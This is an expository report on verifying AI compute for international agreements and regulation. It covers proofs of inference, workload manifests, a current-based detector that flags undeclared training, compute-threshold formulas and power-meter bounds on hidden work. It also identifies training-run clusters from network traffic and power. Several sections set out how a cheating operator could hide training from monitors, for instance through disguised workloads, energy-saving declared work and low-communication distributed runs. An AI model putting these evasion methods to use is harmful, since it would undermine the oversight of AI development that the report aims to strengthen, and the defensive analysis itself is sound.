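Cryptography could let the verifier check an answer without re-running the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced a given response. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that can keep the model's weights secret. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements to pace, or deliberately slow, AI development. But a proof covers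 only the response it comes with, so the verifier would still have to find out whether the chips did any other work.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines re-computation with network taps on a rack of H200s.

### Accounting for every workload

Cankaya's low-trust design applies the same idea to everything a cluster does. It is meant to collect evidence that identifies each forward pass, the hardware that ran it, and when it ran. The hashes that the network taps send to the verifier don't show where one file ends and the next begins, so the operator also writes a manifest. In an entry, the operator might state that the hashes from a certain interval cover the answer to a certain request.

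The operator declares its work in a manifest, which the verifier can check by challenging some of the hashes. The operator must then supply the original data, the manifest entries and the details needed for a replay. After the replay, the isolated computers inside the data centre also check whether the work was inference or training, whether the model was approved and whether the use was allowed. Neither country would trust the other's chips, so each brings its own computers, and a verdict is released only if both sets agree.

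If the operator can't supply data that matches a hash, it has clearly failed the challenge. A replay that gives the wrong output is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cheaters have less to fear if they can blame malfunctions, but treating every bug as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test how often systems fail when the operator is honest, and to agree in advance on how to investigate failures. They would also investigate any mismatch between the results from the two sets of computers.

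The design assumes that a country that cheats will want to hide it. The country has reason to comply if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm from exposure, exceeds what it expects to gain by cheating. This makes random sampling effective even at very low rates. If the verifier replayed one answer in a million, an operator who falsified three million answers would have about a 5 per cent chance of escaping every check. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so falsified records would have to pass tests developed later.

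Matching outputs are not quite enough, because a modified model may give an easy question the same answer as the approved one. Cankaya suggests the verifier could also require hashes of the model's intermediate results.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. It should use existing parts, so that countries could deploy it within weeks or months. The design is still a working draft. The replay should account for all, or almost all, of the data that leaves the cluster, but front-end links also carry administrators' sessions, file transfers and messages between management programs. Cankaya asks other engineers how feasible it is to account for all of this traffic.

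### Whether to verify inference first

A verifier could simplify the task by allowing no training on monitored chips. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as establishing that monitored chips run only permitted models. This approach could support a global pause on training. *AI 2040*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, recommends starting with inference-only verification and verifying training later.

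Plan A is a proposed agreement between the US and China under which each side's auditors would monitor the other's data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the US could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were in sites open to US auditors. The verification technology would take one to two years to get ready.

Inference is easier to check than training because the weights stay fixed. The verifier loads the approved model once and then needs only the text of a conversation and a record of how the software processed it to replay a chatbot's answer. Replaying a segment of a 70-billion-parameter model's training requires an 840 GB checkpoint, the batches of data and enough chips to run the training steps.

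Inference-only verification can't support rules that permit some training, as the EU and US state laws do. Training verification would instead check that a run kept to agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui calls training verification arguably more demanding but notes that it would let some training continue. Lui still thinks inference-only verification is useful and doesn't call for a rush into training verification, but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification.

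Reinforcement learning is another reason for caution, because monitored chips could generate the answers while hidden chips updated the weights. A verifier that checked only for permitted models would also have to limit what the answers were used for, or make sure there were few hidden chips.

Neither kind of verification is ready. David (in Somerville), writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, it is still an open question whether governments could deploy inference verification quickly.

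### Declaring how a company divides its chips

Companies could start with a less detailed declaration. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the chips they can see are used as reported, and that the company has no others. Lifland argues that almost any plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs both checks, even if the plan never mentions computation. For instance, a company told to delay the internal use of a new model could run it on chips the auditors didn't know about.

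Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the records needed to declare work and check the declaration. The company would keep a database listing each workload's GPU-hours, chip type, user, model and data. The database would resemble a scheduler's log, but it would also include each workload's purpose, and auditors would test the entries.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with further measures auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even during a slowdown. If that meant 6,000 misreported chips in a fleet of 100,000 H100s, those chips would need about 16 months to perform 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of their peak rate. A 6 per cent error may be tolerable for a rule about the share of computing that goes to research,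 but it could conceal a large training run.

### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

Re-running work requires access to the operator's data. A verifier with only a current probe can still check whether a chip's activity looks like the work its operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200.

Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training and other work, so a disguise their designers hadn't anticipated could fool them. Kimpson's detector learns only from declared work and flags anything else. To evade it, operators have to make hidden training look like the specific work they declared, which should be harder than making it look like something other than training.

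Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The AI workloads all used the same small language-model design, with 168 million parameters. The declared work was prefill, decode and idle time. The prohibited work was training, both undisguised and disguised in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, disturbing the timing of its steps in two ways, and lowering the chip's power limit.

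The detector divides the current into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each, none of which depends on how large the current is. An isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees, then scores how unusual each window is. Each tree splits the data at random to separate individual windows from the rest. An unusual window tends to separate after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.

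Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work, choosing the score that 95 per cent of their windows fell below. For continuous monitoring, a new window starts every second, and the monitor raises an alarm when three out of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows under each of the five disguises. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting five seconds to four minutes, inside declared serving. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Forty-seven of these bursts are weaker evidence because they began while an alarm was already on. Kimpson counted them only where the monitor flagged no more than a fifth of the windows between bursts.

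The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor raised no alarms in the 28.5 minutes when the chip was serving a model, but with so little data, the true alarm rate during serving could be as high as about six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many for inspectors to follow up by hand, since 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour.

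An alarm means the work was undeclared, not that it was training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. It also flagged a training program that discarded every update, so that no model was trained. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

A conventional classifier did nearly as well when Kimpson trained it on the same chip. It also detected all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms during non-AI work, but it raised three in the 28.5 minutes of serving. The main advantage of Kimpson's method is therefore that the detector can learn without examples of training. It also avoids relying on a classifier built elsewhere, such as the one Gargiulo and Kulp had trained to resist disguises, which labelled all of Kimpson's prefill as training.

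The test was far easier than monitoring a real cluster. It covered one small model on one chip, with no prefill on the test day and no disguises that adapted to the detector. The margin was also thin, with declared work scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71. A company that serves many models under changing demand would have to declare far more kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test how many recordings that would take.

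### Trustworthy baselines

Kimpson's method depends on its baseline, the recordings of declared work used to train the detector and set its threshold. If those recordings are incomplete or made without supervision, the monitor can become unable to detect undeclared work without any alarm to indicate the failure.

Kimpson mainly proposes that the verifier witness the recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training. The recordings should also cover several sessions. In a rough check, a baseline from about four minutes of one serving run flagged 29 per cent of the serving windows from other days, compared with 11 per cent of those from the rest of the same run.

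The verifier should then test the monitor with fresh examples of every declared workload. When Kimpson left prefill out of the baseline, the detector flagged all the prefill work, which would have alerted a verifier to the gap. In control tests, the verifier runs work that it knows to be training and checks that the monitor flags it. These controls should resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might, because a monitor can catch obvious training and still miss training that is better disguised. The verifier therefore needs examples of training to test the detector, even though the detector doesn't learn from them.

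Arms-control researchers face a similar problem with nuclear warheads. In the template method, inspectors record the radiation signature of one warhead and compare other items with it. The hard part is showing that the first warhead is genuine. If a country passed off a fake as the template, it could get matching fakes accepted too. An AI verifier can replay the declared work before accepting a recording of it as the baseline, an option warhead inspectors lack. Replaying the work would also sharply tighten the limit that power readings place on hidden computation.

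## Can any layer measure the size of a training run?

One common argument for regulating AI models by training compute is that compute can be measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives this as one reason compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that need oversight. Developers can measure it because they know how large their model is, how much data they used and how long their chips ran. An outsider has to get those numbers from hardware readings or take the developer's word for them.

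### Two formulas

The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that the run actually used. The architecture-based estimate starts from the model instead:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token in the forward and backward passes together. The formula works for dense models, where every token uses every weight. For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count must include only the weights that each token uses. If each token uses a tenth of the weights, the full parameter count would give an answer ten times too high.

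The second formula also leaves out part of attention, the calculation that relates each token to the others in the text, which takes more computation as texts get longer. The omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, according to Erben's *Training compute thresholds* (a study for the EU with the same title as Heim and Koessler's paper).

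The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models set out both formulas and let developers use either of them or another method. The developer must document its assumptions and believe that its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore comply even if the model had really used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

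In the guidelines, the Commission applies the formulas to eight models with roughly one billion parameters to justify a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which helps define a general-purpose model. Six of the calculations use the architecture. For example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The other two use chip-hours. For one of these, the Commission multiplied the developer's published figure of 370,000 H100-hours by the chip's peak rate and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent to get 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

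The guidelines' wording could also mislead a developer. The Commission asks for the average "GPU utilisation", which is also the name of the Nvidia reading that can show 100 per cent when only one multiprocessor is busy. The Commission's examples only make sense if the term means the share of the GPU's peak arithmetic rate that is actually used.

Erben compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the Commission's margin. Erben suggests that developers report both figures and that regulators look more closely when the two differ widely.

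### A worked example with 10,000 H100s

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second ("dense" means that the chip doesn't skip any zeros). The most the cluster could have done is

10,000 × (8.64 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 8.5 × 10^25

At 40 per cent utilisation, the run comes to 3.4 × 10^25 operations. Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on about 14 trillion tokens would take the same number of operations.

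With 8-bit numbers the peak rate doubles, so the ceiling rises to 1.7 × 10^26, above the threshold in the US state laws. The run would need about 59 per cent utilisation to reach that threshold. Erben puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent, so a verifier who knew only the number of chips and days could not quite rule out that the run had reached it.

If the verifier also knew that the run used 16-bit numbers, the same range of utilisation would put it between 1.7 × 10^25 and 5.1 × 10^25. That whole range is above the EU threshold and below the American one, so a threefold uncertainty is tolerable for this cluster. It would not be tolerable for a cluster half the size, because the range would start just below the EU threshold of 10^25.

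| Factor | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Scheduler and cloud records | The run may also have used chips elsewhere |
| Time | Scheduler and cloud records; power meters show when large jobs start and stop | The chips may have done other work in between |
| Peak rate | The manufacturer's specifications | The verifier must know the number format, which usually comes from the developer |
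| Utilisation | None | Chip counters record activity, whether or not it advanced the run |

No layer supplies the utilisation factor. A chip's tensor activity comes closest, but it doesn't show the number format and includes work that the training algorithm did not require. Developers generally calculate utilisation from the model, by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations needed per token and dividing by the peak rate. If a developer puts that figure into the hardware formula, the chips, seconds and peak rate cancel out and leave 6 × parameters × tokens. The hardware estimate then matches the model-based estimate by construction, so the match is not an independent check on either.

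Dean and Larsen propose counting GPU-hours instead of operations, which avoids the need to know utilisation or number format. But a GB200 can do far more computation in an hour than an H100, so a rule based on GPU-hours would need agreed conversion rates between chips. It would also treat a badly run cluster as having done as much training as an efficient one that used the same number of GPU-hours.

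### What the chips execute and what the law counts

Even an exact count of the operations on every chip would measure hardware operations, not the legal total. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens instead estimates model operations, which are the operations the training algorithm requires.

Recomputation is probably the most common reason for a gap between the hardware total and the legal total. Storing activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again later. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the hardware total from six operations per weight per token to eight. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave recomputation out of the legal total, so two companies could train identical models and have the same legal total even though one company's chips did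 a third more arithmetic.

Failed work also adds to the hardware total. When a chip fails, the run returns to its last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. This effect seems small, as Erben cites an estimate that failures every three hours cut utilisation by only about 1 per cent in the training of Llama 3. Abandoned experiments could matter much more. The guidelines exclude research that contributes to a model only through what people learn from it, but a power meter cannot distinguish an abandoned experiment from the run that followed it.

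Recent Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications when two of every four weights are zero, and Nvidia advertises a peak rate twice as high for this sparse mode. A verifier who used that figure for a dense run would double the estimate. For a sparse run, Erben would count only the operations on nonzero weights.

The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Training a model with 8-bit numbers takes roughly half the chip time of training it with 16-bit numbers, but the legal total is the same. Where the format is uncertain, Erben recommends assuming the smallest one in use, which gives the highest peak speed and is more likely to overstate the total than understate it.

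Some operations legally count toward the size of a training run but take place outside the training job. If a developer uses a model to generate training data and keeps the data private, the guidelines count the operations used to generate it. They also count rejected data, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the operations for all 100. The chips that generated those samples may be in another building, and their work looks like ordinary serving.

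The architecture formula also omits this work, because it counts only the tokens used for training. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. By Erben's figures, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training passes would have included about 0.2 per cent of the total.

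| Work | Operation counter on the chips | 6 × parameters × tokens | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes of the final run | Included | Included | Included |
| Recomputed activations | Included | Left out | May be left out |
| Abandoned experiments | Included | Left out | May be left out |
| Testing the model's abilities | Included | Left out | May be left out |
| Generating private training data | Included if those chips have counters | Left out | Included |
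| Filler work to smooth power draw | Included | Left out | Not mentioned |

A regulator therefore needs the developer to explain what each part of a hardware count was for, even if nobody disputes the count itself.

### How much work a power meter could miss

Power meters don't require trusting the owner's counters, but the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham calculated how much undeclared work this variation could hide. They assume a perfect meter that the operator cannot tamper with. They also assume that the declared work really ran. A meter cannot confirm this, so the verifier would have to establish it by other means, such as replaying the work.

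The calculation uses the total energy over a period, E, which has three parts:

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_hid × C_hid + E₀

C_dec and C_hid are the numbers of declared and hidden operations. Each r is the average energy per operation of that kind, and E₀ is the overhead, such as the energy an idle chip uses. The verifier sees E and knows C_dec, but has none of the other values.

An honest operator might have a good reason for a high reading, since its declared work could have involved numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply. The verifier can raise an alarm only if the reading is higher than any honest run could produce:

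E > r_max × C_dec + E₀,max

A cheating operator does the opposite of what the verifier has to allow for. It runs the declared work with as little energy per operation as possible, r_min, keeps the overhead low, and spends the energy it has saved on hidden work. The most hidden work it can fit under the alarm level is

C_hid = [(r_max − r_min) × C_dec + (E₀,max − E₀,min)] / r_hid

where r_hid is now the lowest energy at which the chip can perform a hidden operation. This is the energy budget. To turn it into a fraction, Kimpson, Baker and Graham divide by C_max, the number of operations the chip could perform in the whole period if it did nothing but work in the declared number format. Writing h for C_dec / C_max, the share of that capacity taken up by declared work, and ΔE₀ for the range of the overhead, the result is

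β_energy = h × (r_max − r_min) / r_hid + ΔE₀ / (r_hid × C_max)

More declared work gives the operator more cover, so this limit rises with h. But hidden work also needs time on the chip, and the declared work leaves at most a share of 1 − h free. If the chip runs the hidden format γ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity limit is

β_capacity = (1 − h) × γ

The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. One limit rises with h and the other falls, so the operator does best by choosing the h at which they are equal.

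### Results on the A100

In the main calculation for the A100, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, a format the verifier has confirmed, and takes 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden work could use 8-bit integers, which the chip is specified to process twice as fast, so γ is 2.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran a separate experiment to measure the energy of a hidden operation. They filled part of a ten-second window with a fixed amount of 16-bit work, added varying amounts of 8-bit work on zeros, and left the chip idle for the rest. The energy rose by 0.53 picojoules for each added operation. They used 0.51, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, to avoid understating what an operator could hide. The overhead could vary by about 41 watts between a chip that had not yet started work and one that had just finished a heavy job, including an allowance for error in the readings.

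With these numbers, the two limits meet where

2.14h + 0.26 = 2 × (1 − h)

This gives h = 0.42 and β = 1.16. When declared work uses 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the declared work.

β can be above 1 without the chip exceeding its physical limits, because β measures hidden 8-bit operations against the chip's capacity for 16-bit operations. The chip has 58 per cent of its time left and can run 8-bit work at double speed, which gives 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the chip could have performed if it had spent the whole period on 16-bit work.

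The true limit may be lower, because the calculation assumes the operator can combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work. To test how much an operator could achieve in practice, Kimpson, Baker and Graham built pairs of runs with matching energy on another A100. The honest run multiplied numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply. The cheating run did the same number of declared operations on numbers that take less, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. This hidden work took up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, nearly twice the amount of declared work, without exceeding the alarm level. The worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is too much hidden work for a power meter alone to be a reliable check.

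The verifier can do better with more information. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Largest possible β |
|---|---|
| The verifier has confirmed the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier knows the chip's operating conditions and re-runs the declared work to measure its energy | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a tested language-model layer | 0.071 |
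| The chip has a program and data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Re-running the work helps because the verifier no longer has to allow for the full range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, only for any difference between its chips and the operator's. The calculation uses a difference of 0.05 picojoules, which is reasonable for identical chips, since three more A100s of the same model agreed with the first to within 2 or 3 per cent. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might be more realistic for chips from different manufacturers, β would be about 0.54.

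A larger obstacle is that the verifier needs to know the operator's clock speed, and therefore the voltage. Re-running the work without this information leaves β at about 1, hardly better than before. Chips could report their clock speed in a signed message, or an antenna might pick it up from outside, but neither method is ready to use.

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on what the operator wants to hide. Multiplying zeros uses very little energy but does no useful work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore measured a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted to 8-bit integers and processing real text. The layer used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. They present this as one example of useful work and do not claim that all useful work needs as much energy.

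They also consider an operator whose hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, since 8-bit integers are a poor choice for training a frontier model. That alone lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66. The assumption suits the A100 better than later chips such as the H100, which can also use 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format DeepSeek has used in training.

Nobody has extended the calculation to a cluster, where the operator could also choose how to spread declared work among the chips. If the fractions held for the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, a β of 1.16 would allow almost 10^26 hidden operations over 100 days. A β of 0.34 would allow 2.9 × 10^25, still well above the EU threshold, and a β of 0.059 would allow about 5 × 10^24. A meter could rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations on a cluster of this size only if nearly all the extra conditions were met.

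Most of the remaining uncertainty in the best case comes from overhead. A trusted reading of the overhead would halve β again, to 0.030.

### Anthropic's figures as a test of outside estimates

People outside the AI companies already estimate the size of training runs without any of these readings. They usually can't check their estimates, because the companies keep the figures secret. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

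Anthropic did not give a total for each model, so the size of the errors is unknown. But one forecaster showed how his own estimate could have gone wrong. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess that the Claude Opus 4 models had initially taken about 3 × 10^26 operations. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters (the weights each token uses) and 120 training tokens per parameter:

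6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

His new guess has 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Two moderate changes cut the total by a factor of four. The estimate sets the number of tokens in proportion to the number of parameters, so the total grows with the square of the model's size. Making the model 31 per cent smaller therefore roughly halves the total, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again.

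Nesov also changed his assumption about training from 8-bit to 16-bit and lowered his assumed utilisation for serving from 60 to 70 per cent to about 40 per cent, so that the smaller model would still fit his figures for Anthropic's profit margins. Both sets of assumptions fit the public evidence, but they put the run on opposite sides of 10^26. Scheduler records would have helped. Nesov's first guess implied computing equivalent to about 50,000 H100s and his second about 25,000, a difference that should be obvious from a cloud bill.

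Anthropic's disclosure also weakens another check. Erben suggests that regulators could look for models that perform better than their declared computation would predict, since this might mean the developer had left something out. But Kaplan attributes much of Claude's recent progress to better algorithms, so an honest developer with efficient methods would look much like one that had under-reported its computation. Performance can also change a lot after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

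As training becomes more efficient, verifiers need more accurate estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A run of 10^25 operations would take less than an eighth of what the 10,000 H100s could do in 100 days with 16-bit numbers, so an error of that size in the estimate for the cluster could hide the whole run.

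### Testing a counter on known runs

The most direct way to settle the question would be to build an operation counter whose readings the chip signs, as O'Gara and colleagues propose, and test it on work whose size the verifier already knows. Single matrix multiplications would be a good start, because the matrix sizes determine the number of operations, so any error in the counter would show up at once.

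The next step would be to test the counters on a complete training run with open code, data and logs. The verifier could calculate the model's operations from its architecture, then add those used to recompute activations, repeat steps after failures and do any filler work. The result should match the combined count from all the chips. Repeating the run with 8-bit numbers, with sparse weights and without recomputation would show whether the counters handle each case correctly. To be worth the trouble, the counters should have a remaining error far smaller than the Commission's 30 per cent margin.

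The same runs could test the other layers cheaply. Engineers could put independent meters on the supply cables, save the scheduler's log and ask outsiders to estimate the total from each source before telling them the answer. This would measure the errors on a working cluster, whereas the best figures available now come from individual A100s. A second team should then try to make the run look smaller than it was, because a dishonest owner may find it easy to distort the readings of a counter that is accurate when the owner cooperates.

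## Can any layer tell which chips belong to one training run?

Even a perfect operation counter on every chip would not give the size of a training run, because someone still has to decide which chips' counts to add up. People often call that set of chips a cluster, but "cluster" can mean the chips wired together on one network, the chips allocated to one job, or the chips contributing to one model.

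The chips wired into one network, the chips running one job and the chips used to produce one model can be very different sets. A cloud company might wire 20,000 chips together and allocate 4,000 of them to a customer's training job. The same customer might use another 3,000 in a different building to generate text for the model to learn from, bringing the total for the model to 7,000. Rules about training runs need that total, which no layer records directly.

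| Meaning of "cluster" | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips wired together | Switch records, cable maps, site inspections | Many unrelated jobs can share a network |
| Chips allocated to one job | Scheduler's log | A run can span several jobs, and a job can contain several runs |
| Chips contributing to one model | Traffic between chips comes closest | Some contributing chips never exchange gradients |

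The set of chips used in a run also changes during the run. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that operators keep spare servers to replace the ones that fail. A list of chips made on the first day may therefore be wrong by the last.

### The executive order's definition

Executive Order 14110, which the US issued in 2023 and later rescinded, defined a cluster partly by how its machines were networked. The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter," be "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and have a combined theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023).

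"Transitively" means that indirect connections count. If server A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. An owner could not claim that A and C were in separate clusters because they had no direct cable between them.

The capacity test was less precise because it did not specify a number format. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit peak, 51,000 at the 8-bit peak, or 25,000 at the 8-bit rate that Nvidia advertises for sparse work. Newer sites are well above the threshold on most readings of the test. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest data centres, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, at about 3 × 10^20 operations per second, assuming 8-bit training at 30 per cent utilisation. That implies a theoretical peak of 10^21, ten times the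 order's threshold.

Owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A regulator could check this by counting chips and tracing cables, without learning anything about what the chips were computing. But the definition of a cluster missed chips spread over several sites if each site was below the threshold, and it did not distinguish a large cluster training one model from one serving many customers.

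The single-site condition mattered most in the order's plan for cloud companies to report foreign customers. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own test, the plan covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the definition. A foreign customer who split a run of that size between two smaller data centres would have fallen outside this interim test. The order's separate reporting duty for AI developers included a model's operations wherever they took place, so it did not have this gap.

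### Finding groups in the traffic

Cloud companies often can't see which of a customer's servers are working on which job. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, worked out the boundaries between jobs from records that network switches already produce. Their method has three steps:

1. The switches record the sender, receiver, start time, size and duration of each flow of data.
2. The software starts with every GPU in a group of its own. Whenever two GPUs exchange data, it merges their groups.
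3. The software then merges any groups that occupy exactly the same servers.

The last step is necessary because traffic inside a server does not pass through the switches. In many training setups, each GPU in a server holds a different part of the model and exchanges gradients only with its counterparts in other servers. A job on four servers with eight GPUs each could therefore look like eight separate groups of four GPUs.

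Gradient exchanges should be easy to find in this traffic. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a study of congestion in shared training clusters, compared them with the data that chips pass along when a model's layers are split across several servers. The gradient exchanges were 7.5 times as large for a Llama model and 29.4 times as large for a GPT model.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on 2,880 GPUs in a cluster that several teams shared. It used one minute of traffic to sort the GPUs into 19 training jobs, and the teams running the jobs helped confirm the result by hand. In five other jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the method correctly identified which pairs of GPUs were exchanging gradients and which were passing data between layers. The platform has used the method since October 2024 to find out why jobs are slow.

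This is good evidence that traffic can reveal which chips belong to the same job when nobody is hiding it. The test cluster was about a tenth the size of the 30,000-chip run described earlier, and its users cooperated. The method also assumes that chips only communicate with others in the same job. It would merge two jobs if they communicated even once, or if each used half of the GPUs in the same servers. On a cluster that also served models, chips that shared the serving work would form groups too.

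### Allocation records and power

Schedulers already sort chips by job on a large scale. The Perlmutter study assumed the scheduler's log was correct when it matched chip readings to jobs, so it did not test whether a job in the log matched a training run. A run that restarts after a failure may appear as several jobs. A verifier could link them through the storage network, since each new job must load the checkpoint that the previous one saved.

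Power draw is another clue, because it rises and falls together across chips that are training synchronously. A verifier could meter each rack and look for matching patterns. Even if two unrelated runs both had steps of about a second, they would not stay aligned for long. If one run's steps took 1.00 seconds and the other's took 1.01, the slower run would fall a full step behind in about 100 seconds.

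Interruptions might be even more useful than the regular training cycle. When one failed chip stalls a run, power should drop in every rack working on that run and stay high in the others. A meter too slow to register the training cycle could still detect that drop.

The evidence for using power this way is indirect. Vercellino and colleagues saw the shared pattern on up to 64 GPUs, but they already knew which servers were on the job. Sorting unlabelled racks into runs is harder, especially if the operator smooths the load with batteries or filler work. Racks on different runs can also show the same power changes, for example when a congested switch slows two jobs at once.

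### Runs across several data centres

A company can train one model at several of its own sites if the links between them are fast enough. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses a model with 72 trillion parameters as its example of what a 10-gigawatt cluster might train. If ten sites each held a copy of that model and summed 16-bit gradients in a ring, each would send about 259 terabytes per training step. That much traffic would need dedicated fibre between the sites, which an inspector should be able to find easily. The sites would also work in step, so power meters in different cities could show the same pattern if the meters' clocks agreed closely enough.

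Low-communication training removes most of this evidence. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares only the overall change in its weights. The sites average these changes, update their copies and repeat. To save more bandwidth, they can send only the largest changes and round them to a few bits.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest published run of this kind by total computation. The run trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. This took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or roughly a two-hundredth of the US state threshold. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates.

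Each participant sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using 14 bits for each value and its position, which came to about 2 GB per round of 30 steps. In ordinary training with 20 copies of the model and 16-bit gradients, each participant would have sent about 8,200 GB over the same 30 steps. Even so, each participant uploaded about 1.6 MB a second on average, which is above the limit of 1 MB a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest for traffic between servers. Each also downloaded much more than it uploaded, because it needed everyone else's updates.

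Participants uploaded their updates to storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded them from there. A switch at one site would therefore record traffic to and from Cloudflare, which has many other customers, but not the addresses of the other participants. A method that looks at one minute of traffic would also probably miss the exchanges, since a randomly chosen minute would overlap with one only about 10 per cent of the time.

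In this case, membership was public anyway because the project coordinated the run through a blockchain, a shared public record. Lidin and colleagues used it to count at least 70 participants. A developer that wanted to hide a run would not keep such a public record.

Slow power meters might still help, because all the participants paused at about the same time every 21 minutes. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that participants exchanged updates only every 38 minutes when they trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier model, over the internet. Developers could also vary the interval to obscure the pattern.

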